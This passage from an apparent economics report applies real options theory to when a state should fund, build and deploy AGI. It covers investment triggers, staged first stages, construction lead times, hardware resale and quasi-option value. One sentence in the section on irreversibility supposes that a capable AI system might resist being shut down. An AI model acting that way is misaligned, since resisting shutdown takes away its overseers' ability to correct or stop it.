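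In the third row, volatility is just as high, but each year of delay costs 20% of the programme's value, or $60 billion, and the trigger drops back to twice the programme's cost. **A high cost of delay can therefore cancel a high volatility**, so uncertainty alone is not enough to conclude that a state should wait. If the cost of delay is high and volatility is low, the state should build today. At a volatility of 20%, the $300 billion programme is worth starting now if a year's delay costs more than about 13% of its value, or $40 billion. At a volatility of 60%, that threshold rises to 93%.

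The effect of the interest rate depends on what else changes with it. Pindyck holds *δ* fixed, and a rise in *r* from 4% to 7% then lifts the trigger in the first row from 2 to 2.6 times the cost, because paying later saves more. McDonald and Siegel hold the growth of *V* fixed, so *δ* rises along with *r* and the trigger falls to 1.7 times the cost. Their assumption seems closer to the case of a ministry that changes its discount rate, since the change would not affect how fast AGI's benefits grow, though it would make *V* smaller. McDonald and Siegel also point out that if *V* rises and falls with the rest of the economy, more volatility raises the return that risk-averse investors demand. This raises the cost of delay and can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty.

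McDonald and Siegel also let the cost change over time, so their model can add uncertainty to the case of a price falling at 100% a year. In that case, a state with benefits worth $2,000 billion waited until the price fell to $95 billion, when the benefits were worth 21 times the price. If the value of the benefits also has a volatility of 60%, the state should wait until they are worth about 25 times the price. If they are still worth $2,000 billion, that happens when the price reaches $81 billion, only about two months later. When the price falls this fast, the fall accounts for nearly all of the reason to wait.

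### Only bad news counts

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) shows that waiting is valuable only because of possible bad news. An investor should go ahead only if the cost of waiting one period is larger than the probability that next period's news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake. Possible good news doesn't affect the decision, because an investor who waits can still build after hearing it.

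For the project that cost 100 and turned out to be worth 180 or 60, waiting was worth 18.2 more than building at once. Raising the good outcome from 180 to 300 leaves the difference at 18.2, because waiting is then worth 90.9 and building 72.7. Lowering the bad outcome from 60 to 30 increases the difference to 31.8.

People who favour a race to AGI often argue from the size of the prize. By Bernanke's reasoning, a *chance* that AGI will turn out to be worth $30 trillion gives a state with no rivals no reason to start this year. If the programme were already worth that much, the state would have a reason to start now, because each year of delay would lose some of that value.

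Maoz proves the related result that changes to a project's profits do not move the trigger if they affect only profits above it. Maoz has in mind regulations that apply only to very profitable firms. An agreement to share AGI's largest gains with other countries would lower the programme's value, but it would not change when a lone state should start if it took effect only at benefits well above the trigger.

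Progress in AI can also be bad news for a public programme. A breakthrough at a private lab might double everyone's estimate of what AGI is worth and still leave the programme with little to add. A ministry that paid $250 billion a year before such a breakthrough would regret the spending, and this seems more likely than regretting it because AGI turned out to be worthless.

### What a year of waiting would reveal

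Bernanke adds that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the decision to invest. In the standard model, *σ* measures how fast the estimate of *V* moves, not how unsure people are about it. If experts disagreed about whether AGI is worth $30 billion or $30 trillion, but expected to learn nothing next year that would settle the matter, *σ* would be low and waiting for news would gain little. A wide spread of opinion is therefore poor evidence that *σ* is around 60%.

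A state that waited would certainly learn something. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, rates the common signals by how consistent and independent they are. It gives its top rating to trends in computation and in capital investment, and a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's performance to its computation and data. A state can follow all of these while private companies pay for the experiments. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of computation for a frontier training run at about $500 million, and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. Those runs would show whether scaling still works at their own size, but a $250 billion programme would be at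 least 25 times larger, so they would not fully settle whether scaling works at that size.

A state that waits will also learn from the market how much people are willing to pay for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes future demand as the key variable for AI firms' decisions and as extremely uncertain. A few more years of sales would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the systems on sale at the time.

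News about when AGI will arrive is harder to use. Sarma and colleagues report that in a survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. Rewording the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, so the shift is probably real, but a ministry could not tell how large it was from one year's figure. Some well-known forecasters moved their dates later in late 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues think this difference matters little in practice, but it could change the decision for a state whose best wait is between a few months and three years.

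Specific dates and forecasts of economic impact get the lowest rating, and economic impact is most of what *V* measures. Nobody can observe the output of an AGI that doesn't exist, so until somebody built one, waiting would narrow the range of estimates only slowly. Waiting would also not show whether the finished system would be safe, or whether the state's own programme could succeed, which the state can learn only by spending money on it.

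Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the uncertainty "may not resolve before consequential decisions must be made". They recommend that governments agree in advance on what would make them reassess, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or doing more than half of AI research. That would suit the theory, since a trigger is useful only to an investor who acts on it. But they warn against treating such indicators as automatic trip wires. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically in response. If a state does not act when its triggers are reached, its option is worth less than the formula implies.

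### A model of one investor in AGI

Progress in AI has tended to come in large jumps and setbacks, rather than in small daily movements like those of a share price. In 1973 Britain's Lighthill Report concluded that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and investment collapsed. A boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists, ended in the late 1980s with hundreds of AI firms bankrupt. Deep learning started the current boom after 2006. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, built a real options model around such jumps.

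Their investor is a firm or government agency that spends a constant amount *C* each year on research. At any date it has a prototype that would earn some yearly profit if launched. This prospective profit changes only in jumps. Breakthroughs raise it, and backlashes, such as a technical dead end or stricter regulation, lower it. The jumps are random in size and arrive at random times with an average frequency *λ*₁. After a launch, actual profits follow a second jump process with its own frequency, *λ*₂. Useful complementary inventions raise profits, and a consumer backlash or a recession lowers them.

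At each date the investor compares launching now with continuing the research. Gries and Naudé apply value matching and smooth pasting, as in the standard model, and get a trigger for the yearly profit:

*Y\** = [*β*/(*β* − 1)] × *k* × *I*(*T*)

Here *k* is the interest rate minus an allowance for the jumps expected after launch, and *I*(*T*) is everything the investor has spent by year *T*, with interest. The factor *β*/(*β* − 1) has the same role as before, but *β* now depends on the jumps. Because *I*(*T*) keeps growing, the trigger rises while the investor works. At 4% interest, spending $10 billion a year adds up to $123 billion after ten years and $306 billion after twenty.

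The prospective profit's average drift determines whether it ever reaches the trigger. This drift is the frequency of jumps times the difference between the average upward and downward pushes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a jump comes every two years, six in ten jumps are breakthroughs and the rest backlashes, and both kinds average 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. The drift is then 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5), or 5% a year, and at that rate the prospective profit takes about 14 years to double. If backlashes outweigh breakthroughs, the expected time to reach the trigger is infinite. Otherwise the model gives an expected launch date and, from that, the investor's expected total spending.

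Gries and Naudé find that, in general, more frequent or larger jumps could make the launch earlier or later. When they differentiate the formula for the expected time, their proofs have a minus sign where there should be a plus, so a higher trigger can seem to shorten the wait. With the correct sign, the effect of more frequent jumps is still ambiguous, because they raise the prospective profit faster but may also raise the trigger. Better prospects after launch, by contrast, bring the launch forward because they lower the trigger. Gries and Naudé point out that this could tempt a developer to release a prototype that is still unsafe.

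They conclude that the jumps make AGI "too time consuming and expensive for most private entrepreneurs". They expect any builder to be a government, such as that of the US or China, or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba. They think an arms race among so few competitors may be easier to avoid than people had supposed. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) present the model again in *Investing in Artificial Intelligence* and reach much the same conclusion about who will build AGI.

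This conclusion doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. Gries and Naudé never estimate the yearly cost, the frequency of jumps or their size, and with different values the same equations would allow a small firm to succeed in five years. The trigger is also questionable because it includes all past research spending. A developer deciding whether to launch today or continue should ignore money already spent and count only the spending still to come.

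Private spending since 2022 supports part of Gries and Naudé's forecast. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) describes two of the largest plans. Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, announced $500 billion over four years in January 2025, and Elon Musk's companies announced an initial $55 billion in March 2026 for a chip-making project called Terafab. With similar projects, the total is in the high hundreds of billions of dollars over about five years, more than the Manhattan Project or Apollo cost after inflation. As a share of GDP, the measure Berg and Ho used, Apollo would still look larger. Companies can cancel these commitments, but a few very rich firms are paying for most of the investment, as forecast.

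They did not expect newcomers like Anthropic, founded in 2021 and neither a government agency nor a technology giant. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to the company's announcement, cited in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026). The model doesn't account for such a company, because the investor in the model earns nothing until the single launch of an AGI. Real AI labs sell each generation of models and use the sales to persuade investors to pay for the next. This shortens the period that anyone has to fund without evidence of a return, though most private firms still couldn't fund it.

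An AI winter is still possible. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* singles out independent labs as exposed if the industry builds more capacity than customers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut their investment sharply if it fails to produce revenue. An AI winter would reward a state for waiting to invest, but it would also end the private research that was lowering the price of AGI.

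### Odds that nobody knows

McDonald and Siegel assume that an investor knows the probability of every outcome, though not which one will occur. Financial economists can often avoid estimating probabilities and discount rates by finding a traded asset whose price moves with the project's value, as the price of oil futures does with the value of an oil field. Pindyck warns that there may be no such asset for a new product unrelated to existing ones, and that theory then offers no correct discount rate. For AGI, the closest such asset is shares in AI companies, but their prices follow the companies' profits, which leave out most of the medical and military benefits a state cares about.

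One way to model unknown odds is to assume the investor considers a range of probabilities and judges each plan by the worst one. Economists disagree about how this affects timing. A wider range makes the investor wait longer in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002), but act sooner in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004). The second paper gives the example of a project that costs 145, is worth 100 now, and rises or falls in value by half in each of two periods. An investor who is sure the odds are even waits until the project is worth 225, while one who fears that the chance of a rise may be only one in four invests at 150.

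The difference comes from what happens after the investment. Miao and Wang's investor receives the project's full worth on the day of building, which ends the uncertainty, so fear of bad odds lowers only the value of waiting. Nishimura and Ozaki's investor builds a factory and then depends on its profits for years, so the same fear lowers the value of building even more than the value of waiting. The project worth 180 or 60 is of this second type. If the chance of the good outcome could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the cautious investor uses 40%. Building is then worth 7.3 instead of 18.2, and waiting 29.1 instead of 36.4, so the advantage of waiting grows from 18.2 to 21.8.

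A state that paid for AGI would learn what it had bought over many years, so Nishimura and Ozaki's result fits better, and not knowing the odds is probably a reason to wait longer. That reason is weaker than it looks if waiting wouldn't narrow the range of possible odds.

### An option that can lapse

The formula also assumes that the option lasts forever. McDonald and Siegel relax this assumption by giving the opportunity a fixed chance each year of disappearing without warning, and they show that the investor should add that chance to the discount rate. A 16% yearly chance of losing the opportunity would cut the trigger from 6.3 to 2.5 times the cost in the table's second row, and from 2 to about 1.4 times in the first. Officials who fear that their option will lapse at the next election should therefore accept a smaller margin of value over cost.

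*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies real options theory to companies adopting AI, repeats an older warning that a choice is an option only if the investor has a credible right to invest later, a limit on possible losses, and a real decision to make when the time comes. Annual budgets make a state's right to invest later less credible, and its losses would not be limited if it built a system that could then do harm.

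McDonald and Siegel's investor also has no rival trying to build the same thing. Pindyck mentions a market with room for only one firm, where an investor can't wait if a competitor is about to enter. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that both competitors may still hold back if volatility is high enough.

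## Starting small: staged spending and construction times

Every investor so far in this report has paid for the whole project at once, but a government could pay in stages. It could spend $10 billion on a first stage and look at the result before deciding whether to pay for a $250 billion build. Economists call this a compound option, because the first payment buys the right to make the next one with more information. The state therefore doesn't have to choose between investing now and waiting, because it can start the cheaper stage this year and leave the more expensive one for later.

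Staged spending gives the state options that a single purchase does not. The option to abandon lets it stop for good and lose only what it has already spent, less whatever it can sell. The option to expand lets it go on to a larger stage if the smaller one went well. The option to pause lets it stop work and resume later, but this suits a half-dug mine better than an AI laboratory, where idle chips lose value and engineers take other jobs.

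### Learning by waiting and learning by spending

Whether a small early start is worth its cost depends on how the state would learn. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the estimate of a project's value changes whether or not anybody spends money, so an investor can learn without spending anything. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, pointed out that this is only partly true of research and large construction projects. He distinguished input cost uncertainty, which comes from wages, material prices and regulations that change regardless of what the builder does, from technical uncertainty about how much time, effort and material the job will take, which nobody knows until somebody does it.

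Uncertainty about how much work a project needs favors starting early, while uncertainty about prices favors waiting. Suppose a project pays 2.8 on completion. Its first phase costs 1 and has an even chance of finishing the job. Otherwise the project needs a second phase costing 4. The expected cost is 3, so the project fails the NPV rule. But an investor who pays for the first phase and stops if the project is still unfinished gains 0.5 × 2.8 − 1 = 0.4 on average. This investor would learn nothing by waiting. Now suppose a project pays 3.2 and costs 3 today, and next year it is equally likely to cost 2 or 4. Building today gains 0.2. If interest is zero, waiting and building only at the lower price gains 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 on average.

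Pindyck also calculated the highest expected cost at which an investor should start when both kinds of uncertainty are present. In the table, the finished project is worth 10, the investor can spend at most 2 a year, and the interest rate is 5%.

| Technical uncertainty (standard deviation of total cost) | Steady input costs | Input costs swing 10% a year | Input costs swing 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
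| None | 8.9 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| About 47% of expected cost | 10.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| 100% of expected cost | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.6 |

If input costs are steady, an investor who has little idea how hard a project will be should start it even when its expected cost is 13.8 and the result is worth only 10, because the investor can stop if the work goes badly. Swings in input costs of 20% a year are enough to reverse that.

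Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear plants at the end of 1982. The average plant was expected to cost $1,435 per kilowatt in 1985 dollars, would be worth about $2,000 per kilowatt, and took about ten years to build. If engineering had been the only source of uncertainty, utilities should have built at any expected cost up to at least $1,609. But regulators kept changing the requirements after the Three Mile Island accident. If this moved costs by even 7% a year, the limit fell to between $1,251 and $1,293, and most utilities would have done better to wait. At 20% a year, they should have stopped work even on plants that were up to 40% complete.

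Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, had already found a rule for projects where all the learning comes from spending. Their project pays nothing until its last stage is complete, and each stage sharpens the estimate of what it will pay. Call the expected remaining cost *C*, the expected final benefit *μ*, and the standard deviation of that benefit *σ*. They assume that the benefit is normally distributed and that *σ* shrinks in proportion to *C*, so that halving the remaining cost also halves the uncertainty. The investor should then fund the next stage if

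*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *μ*]

where *Y* is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of *Y* above *μ*. It is always larger than *μ*, so the rule accepts some projects that the NPV rule rejects.

For a $250 billion programme, a standard deviation of $125 billion lowers the required benefit to just under $200 billion, and one of $250 billion lowers it to about $76 billion. Once the standard deviation exceeds 1.25 times the remaining cost, the investor should continue even if the expected benefit is zero.

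These numbers depend on the assumption that each dollar spent yields a proportional share of the information. Roberts and Weitzman chose this assumption partly as a compromise between researchers who thought uncertainty falls faster than remaining cost and others who thought it falls more slowly. An AGI programme could be an extreme case of slow learning, in which the small training runs go well but only the largest shows whether the method works. A first stage that revealed nothing about the large build would waste $10 billion.

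Firms seem to treat research differently from construction. In a preliminary draft, *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, Crouzet and Eberly found that American private R&D spending since 1950 has followed the business cycle much less closely than spending on buildings and equipment, with quarterly correlations with output of 0.45 for R&D and 0.73 for buildings and equipment. They suggest this is because uncertainty rises in recessions, which gives firms a reason to delay building a factory but to continue research that would resolve the uncertainty. Other explanations also fit, such as the cost of dismissing and rehiring researchers.

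An AGI programme faces both input-cost and technical uncertainty. Chip prices and regulation could change what it costs to build, and larger training runs might not lead to AGI. A state that spent $10 billion on one more run might learn little that it couldn't have learned by watching the private labs. But watching them wouldn't show whether the government could pool chips from competing companies, hire the right people and keep the result secure. Starting a first stage early is easiest to justify if it tests those things.

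### A $10 billion first stage

Suppose that the first stage costs $10 billion and takes two years. It reveals whether the $250 billion build will produce a system worth $600 billion, which has a 30% chance, or nothing. The state discounts at 5%. If it buys the first stage and builds only after good news, the plan is worth

−10 + 0.3 × (600 − 250) / 1.05² = $85 billion

If it commits the whole $250 billion today and gets the system in two years, the result is

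−250 + 0.3 × 600 / 1.05² = −$87 billion

A state could also do nothing for two years and let other people's work reveal the answer. If the prize has gone by then half the time, waiting idle is worth

0.5 × 0.3 × (600 − 250) / 1.05² = $48 billion

Committing everything early loses money because the state pays for the build even in the 70% of cases where it fails. Early commitment would still lose $70 billion if it delivered the system immediately, two years before the staged plan. Even with that head start, it beats staging only when the chance of success is above about 85%. Paying for the first stage is better than giving up whenever the chance of success is above about 3%.

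The conclusion that staging is better than idle waiting is less secure, because it assumes that a $10 billion start keeps the prize within reach while waiting does not. If both plans face the same risk of losing the prize, idle waiting is better by exactly the $10 billion it saves. When the news is free, the first stage pays for itself only if it lowers the risk of losing the prize by at least 10.5 percentage points. It's far from obvious that a $10 billion programme would do this when rivals are spending hundreds of billions.

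If only spending can reveal the answer, starting the first stage today is better than waiting, even with no rival. A state that waited two years would know no more than it does today, and the best it could do then would be to start the first stage. Its plan would be worth $77 billion, $8 billion less than starting today.

Falling costs make the first stage less useful. If costs fall at the 100% rate used earlier, the price of the large build would drop to $34 billion in two years. Staging would then be worth $144 billion, compared with $133 billion for waiting two years and building without a trial. Once the build costs less than about $16 billion, a $10 billion trial is no longer worth buying.

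### When building takes years

In the staged plan, the state gets its system on the day it decides to build, but a real build would take years. Saman Majd and Robert Pindyck added construction time to the standard model in 1987. Their investor can spend only a limited amount each year, receives nothing until the project is complete, and can stop and restart at no cost. *New Analysis of a Model of Time to Build* (Milne and Whalley, 1996) showed that Majd and Pindyck's solution left out one of the conditions for the best policy, and in effect ignored the value of being able to stop.

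Construction time raises the hurdle even without uncertainty, because the benefits arrive later. If each year's delay reduces a programme's value by 20% and the interest rate is 4%, a $250 billion build spread over three years has to be worth $429 billion to break even. If the state can't stop once it has begun, a volatility of 60% doubles the required value to about $860 billion, as it did for a project built in a day.

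The right to stop lowers the hurdle again, and the effect grows with construction time. In Milne and Whalley's example, with a volatility of 50% and a cost of delay of 12%, the investor should wait until the value is 60% above the NPV rule's threshold for a three-year project, but less than 10% above it for a twelve-year project. During a long build, an investor who can stop learns much of what waiting would have revealed, so the NPV rule is nearly right.

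In 1996 Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that more uncertainty can even lead an investor to start sooner. The project that cost 100 and turned out to be worth 180 or 60 helps to explain why. When building was instant, raising the good outcome did not change the advantage of waiting. But if building takes a year and interest is still 10%, an investor who starts today has the project ready when the news arrives, while one who waits for good news gets it a year later. The better the good outcome, the more the investor loses by that delay. Waiting is ahead by 19.8 when the good outcome is 180 and by 14.9 when it is 300, and starting today is better once it passes 660. By Bernanke's reasoning, a chance that AGI will be worth $30 trillion gave a lone state no reason to start this year, but it does give one if AGI takes years to build.

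Long construction times can make uncertainty speed up investment, but the effect may be small in practice. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modelled an electric utility that has to meet uncertain demand. When a plant took one year to build, more uncertainty led the utility to build later and larger. When it took eight years, more uncertainty barely changed the plan, leading the utility to build only slightly earlier and smaller. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that when construction takes long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment but a lot discourages it. The range of uncertainty that encourages investment widens as construction takes longer.

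### How long the parts take

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long AI companies wait between planning an investment in computing power and being able to use it.

| Main constraint | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
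| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to construction time. A $10 billion first stage would therefore take two or three years, so the two years in the example are slightly optimistic. A $250 billion build is close to the scale at which the world needs new chip factories. If the state ordered nothing for it until the first stage ended, the whole programme would take six to eight years, compared with four or five if it committed everything at once.

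Epoch AI expects private investors to scale up in stages anyway. Because returns are uncertain, they would rather grow tenfold, see what customers pay, and decide again than gamble on growing a thousandfold. But with longer lead times, they wait longer to see the results of each stage. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch AI estimates it would take until around 2035.

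Some projects go much faster than the table suggests. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and by September 2026 its successor, Colossus 2, was the largest data centre in operation, at an estimated 946 megawatts. Others take longer. Epoch AI expected Meta's 1.5-gigawatt Hyperion to take four or five years.

A state may be able to save the most time on electricity. Power plants above three gigawatts have historically taken about five years, but Berg and Ho note that Washington could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. They estimate that generating capacity for their 7.4-gigawatt project would cost about $8 billion, or roughly 3% of a $250 billion budget. Permits cost even less, and the state can apply for them before it funds anything else.

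A state could therefore use the first stage to shorten later construction as well as to learn, by securing sites, permits and power while it decides about the rest. A power plant also keeps most of its value if the state abandons AGI. The state has the least reason to buy chips early, because they take about six months to arrive in modest numbers and get cheaper every year. Orders large enough to need a new factory are an exception, because waiting for first-stage results before placing them delays the chips by several years.

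### What a company's pilot can teach a state

Gaurav Tewari of Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI, modelled a similar choice for companies in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. A company can deploy today's AI, run a pilot, or wait one period. If it deploys, it earns money at once but benefits from only part of later progress, because it has built its systems around today's models. A pilot earns nothing but teaches the company skills that make later deployment more profitable. Running a pilot is better than waiting when the expected value of those skills is greater than the pilot's cost.

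In one of Tewari's examples, where early deployment captures 20% of later progress, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098, in arbitrary units. If deployment captures 80%, it is worth 0.358 and is the best option. More uncertainty raises the value of piloting and waiting but not of deploying, and faster expected progress can be a reason to deploy later.

Part of this applies to a state. Buildings and power supplies can serve several generations of chips, so a state that buys them early can still benefit from most later progress, whereas stockpiling this year's chips would capture very little of it. Experience of running a secure site would remain useful when the AI model changed. But Tewari's company adopts a technology that other people keep improving, while a state trying to build the first AGI has to produce some of the progress itself. Tewari's model has only two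 periods and treats competition as a fixed cost of delay. It also assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot, so the model can't represent a first stage that the state buys to find out whether the project will work.

### First stages that never end

Tewari warns that a pilot with no rule for ending it "can become a recurring cost center". The danger is greater for a government because, by the time the first stage produces results, contractors and employees depend on the project, members of Congress have sites in their districts, and the agency that reports the results wants the second stage.

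Suppose that in the staging example there is some chance that the state builds anyway after bad news and wastes $250 billion. If that chance is above 24%, staging is worth less than waiting idle, which is worth $48 billion. If it is above 54%, the state would do better never to start than to stage its spending.

Public projects have continued in this way. Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied six federal technology programmes in their 1991 book *The Technology Pork Barrel* and found that political support could outlast the economic case. President Carter tried to cancel one of them, the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, in 1977, but Congress kept funding it until 1983, by which time it had spent about $1.7 billion. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but almost everyone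 on the project carried on, though the war with Japan gave them another reason to do so.

Governments do sometimes stop projects they have started. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to subsidise substitutes for oil and closed it in 1986, after oil prices had fallen. In 1993 it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion. Pindyck describes a public agency in Washington State that cancelled four of its five nuclear plants, each between 5% and 50% complete, and a private utility that gave up on a plant more than 90% complete.

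These cases are too few to show whether the real chance of continuing after bad news is above or below 24%. In most of them the decision to stop came late, after costs had risen far above the original estimates or the market had collapsed. A poor result from a $10 billion trial would be less obvious and easier to explain away. Congress could make stopping the default by funding only the first stage until it votes for the second, but a programme that was going well could then lose its funding in an ordinary budget dispute.

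## Two things that cannot be undone: the money spent and the system built

Discussions of a national AGI programme tend to treat paying for AGI, creating it and using it as one step, but a government could do these years apart, and some are harder to undo than others. A state can end a failed programme and get back some of the money, but it may never be able to recall a system it has built.

### How much of the money comes back

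If 80% of a $250 billion programme went on hardware, as Berg and Ho assumed, the state would own $200 billion of equipment with some resale value. Chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, so a buyer should pay about two-thirds of the original price for a one-year-old chip and 45% for a two-year-old one. After two years the state could recover about $90 billion, a little over a third of what it spent.

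Companies that own chips expect them to hold their value better than that. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half. Writing a chip down evenly over five years leaves 60% of its value after two. Rental prices held up even better during the shortage of early 2026, when the ageing H100 became more expensive to rent.

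All of this evidence comes from a boom. A government would be most likely to sell after AI had disappointed, when other owners were selling too. In his 1990 survey, Pindyck treats most of the cost of a steel plant as sunk for the same reason. The owner can sell the plant to another steelmaker, but in a bad market it is worth little to any of them.

In the earlier staging example, a state that committed the whole $250 billion at once lost $87 billion on average. Reselling the hardware would reduce that loss but not eliminate it. If the state could sell the hardware for $90 billion in the 70% of cases where the build failed, the average loss would fall to $30 billion. If the hardware sold for a third of that price, the average loss would be $68 billion.

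### What a state cannot recall

A finished AI model is a very large file of numbers, which the state can delete completely if the only copies are in a guarded building, but not once someone has stolen or published one. Even after deletion, the engineers who built it would know how to make another, and the rest of the world would know that it is possible. Deployment makes the system harder to withdraw, because firms reorganise around it and dismiss the people who used to do the work. A sufficiently capable system might also resist being shut down.

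Creation is therefore partly reversible while the state keeps the system confined, but deployment may not be reversible at all. The investor in the earlier examples could lose at most the price of the project, whereas a harmful AGI could cause losses many times larger than what the state paid to build it.

### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists worked on this problem before real options theory existed. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a tract of wilderness that a government could develop now or later but could never restore, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They found that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back from an irreversible act, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of holding back "quasi-option value".

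Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out a simple version with two periods and no discounting. Applied to an AGI that already exists, it might look like this. Deploying the system this year brings $100 billion this year. After that it is worth $2,000 billion if it is safe, which has a 90% chance, and costs $5,000 billion if it is harmful. Deploying now is worth

100 + 0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = $1,400 billion

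A planner who expects to learn nothing compares the value of deploying now with the $1,300 billion from deploying next year, and deploys now. But if the planner will learn by next year whether the system is safe, they can wait and deploy only if it is, which makes waiting worth 0.9 × $2,000 billion = $1,800 billion. The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with this information and without it, or $500 billion.

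Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as the tax that a planner who ignores learning should put on immediate development. Here the planner should wait, because the tax is larger than the $100 billion cost of a year's delay. Irreversibility alone does not justify waiting, though. If the chance of harm were below 2%, the tax would be below $100 billion and the planner should deploy at once. The option value of waiting used in earlier sections differs slightly from quasi-option value, as Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?*. Quasi-option value measures only what learning adds for someone who waits, while the option value of waiting also subtracts the cost of waiting, which makes it $400 billion in this example.

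The argument assumes that the state can learn whether the AGI is harmful without deploying it, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. If only deployment can reveal the answer, a small trial may be worth running for the same reason as a $10 billion first stage, depending on how much harm the trial could do. If releasing the AGI to 1% of users revealed whether it was harmful and exposed the country to 1% of the harm, the expected harm from the trial would be about $5 billion, and it would clearly be worth running. If a harmful system could spread from the trial to everyone, the expected harm would be the full $500 billion.

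### Adopting slowly while watching for harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same reasoning to a technology such as generative AI that can spread through a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. With probability *μ*, the new technology will turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at an average rate *λ*, and every sector using the technology then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality. With probability *η*, a sector that has switched cannot switch back.

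Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so *μ* falls over time. A risk-neutral planner should move a sector to the new technology when

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) − (*α* − *δ*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

Here *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the qualities of the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ their growth rates, *α* how well the new technology suits the sector, *δ* the damage and *ρ* the discount rate. The left side is the extra output the sector would gain this year. The right side is the chance that disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

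In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors would be stuck. The yearly chance that a given sector is hit and stuck is thus 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. A stuck sector loses the old technology's output forever, which at their discount and growth rates is worth 50 years of current output. Even the sector with the least at risk should therefore stay with the old technology until the new one is about 25% better or the danger looks smaller.

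Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth delays full adoption because damage grows with capability, which makes a disaster worse, and because the output lost by waiting is smaller relative to the output still to come. In their formula, the faster-growing technology starts to spread earlier, after about nine years instead of 18, but takes far longer to reach the most vulnerable sectors. If the damage is smaller than the output gained, faster growth speeds adoption instead.

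Several of the model's assumptions favour a slow rollout. The planner values output, so the model leaves out people who die during those decades for want of a cure. A disaster reveals itself at the same rate whether one sector or every sector uses the technology, which is the independent learning of the wilderness problem. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption because people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that early use might teach society how to use the technology safely, or might add to the danger. The technology also improves at the same pace while nobody uses it. Waiting therefore delays its use but not its progress, so the model gives no reason to avoid paying for development early.

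### Counting the people who die during the delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, but in this working paper he calculates what people alive today would lose from delay. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure disease and ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

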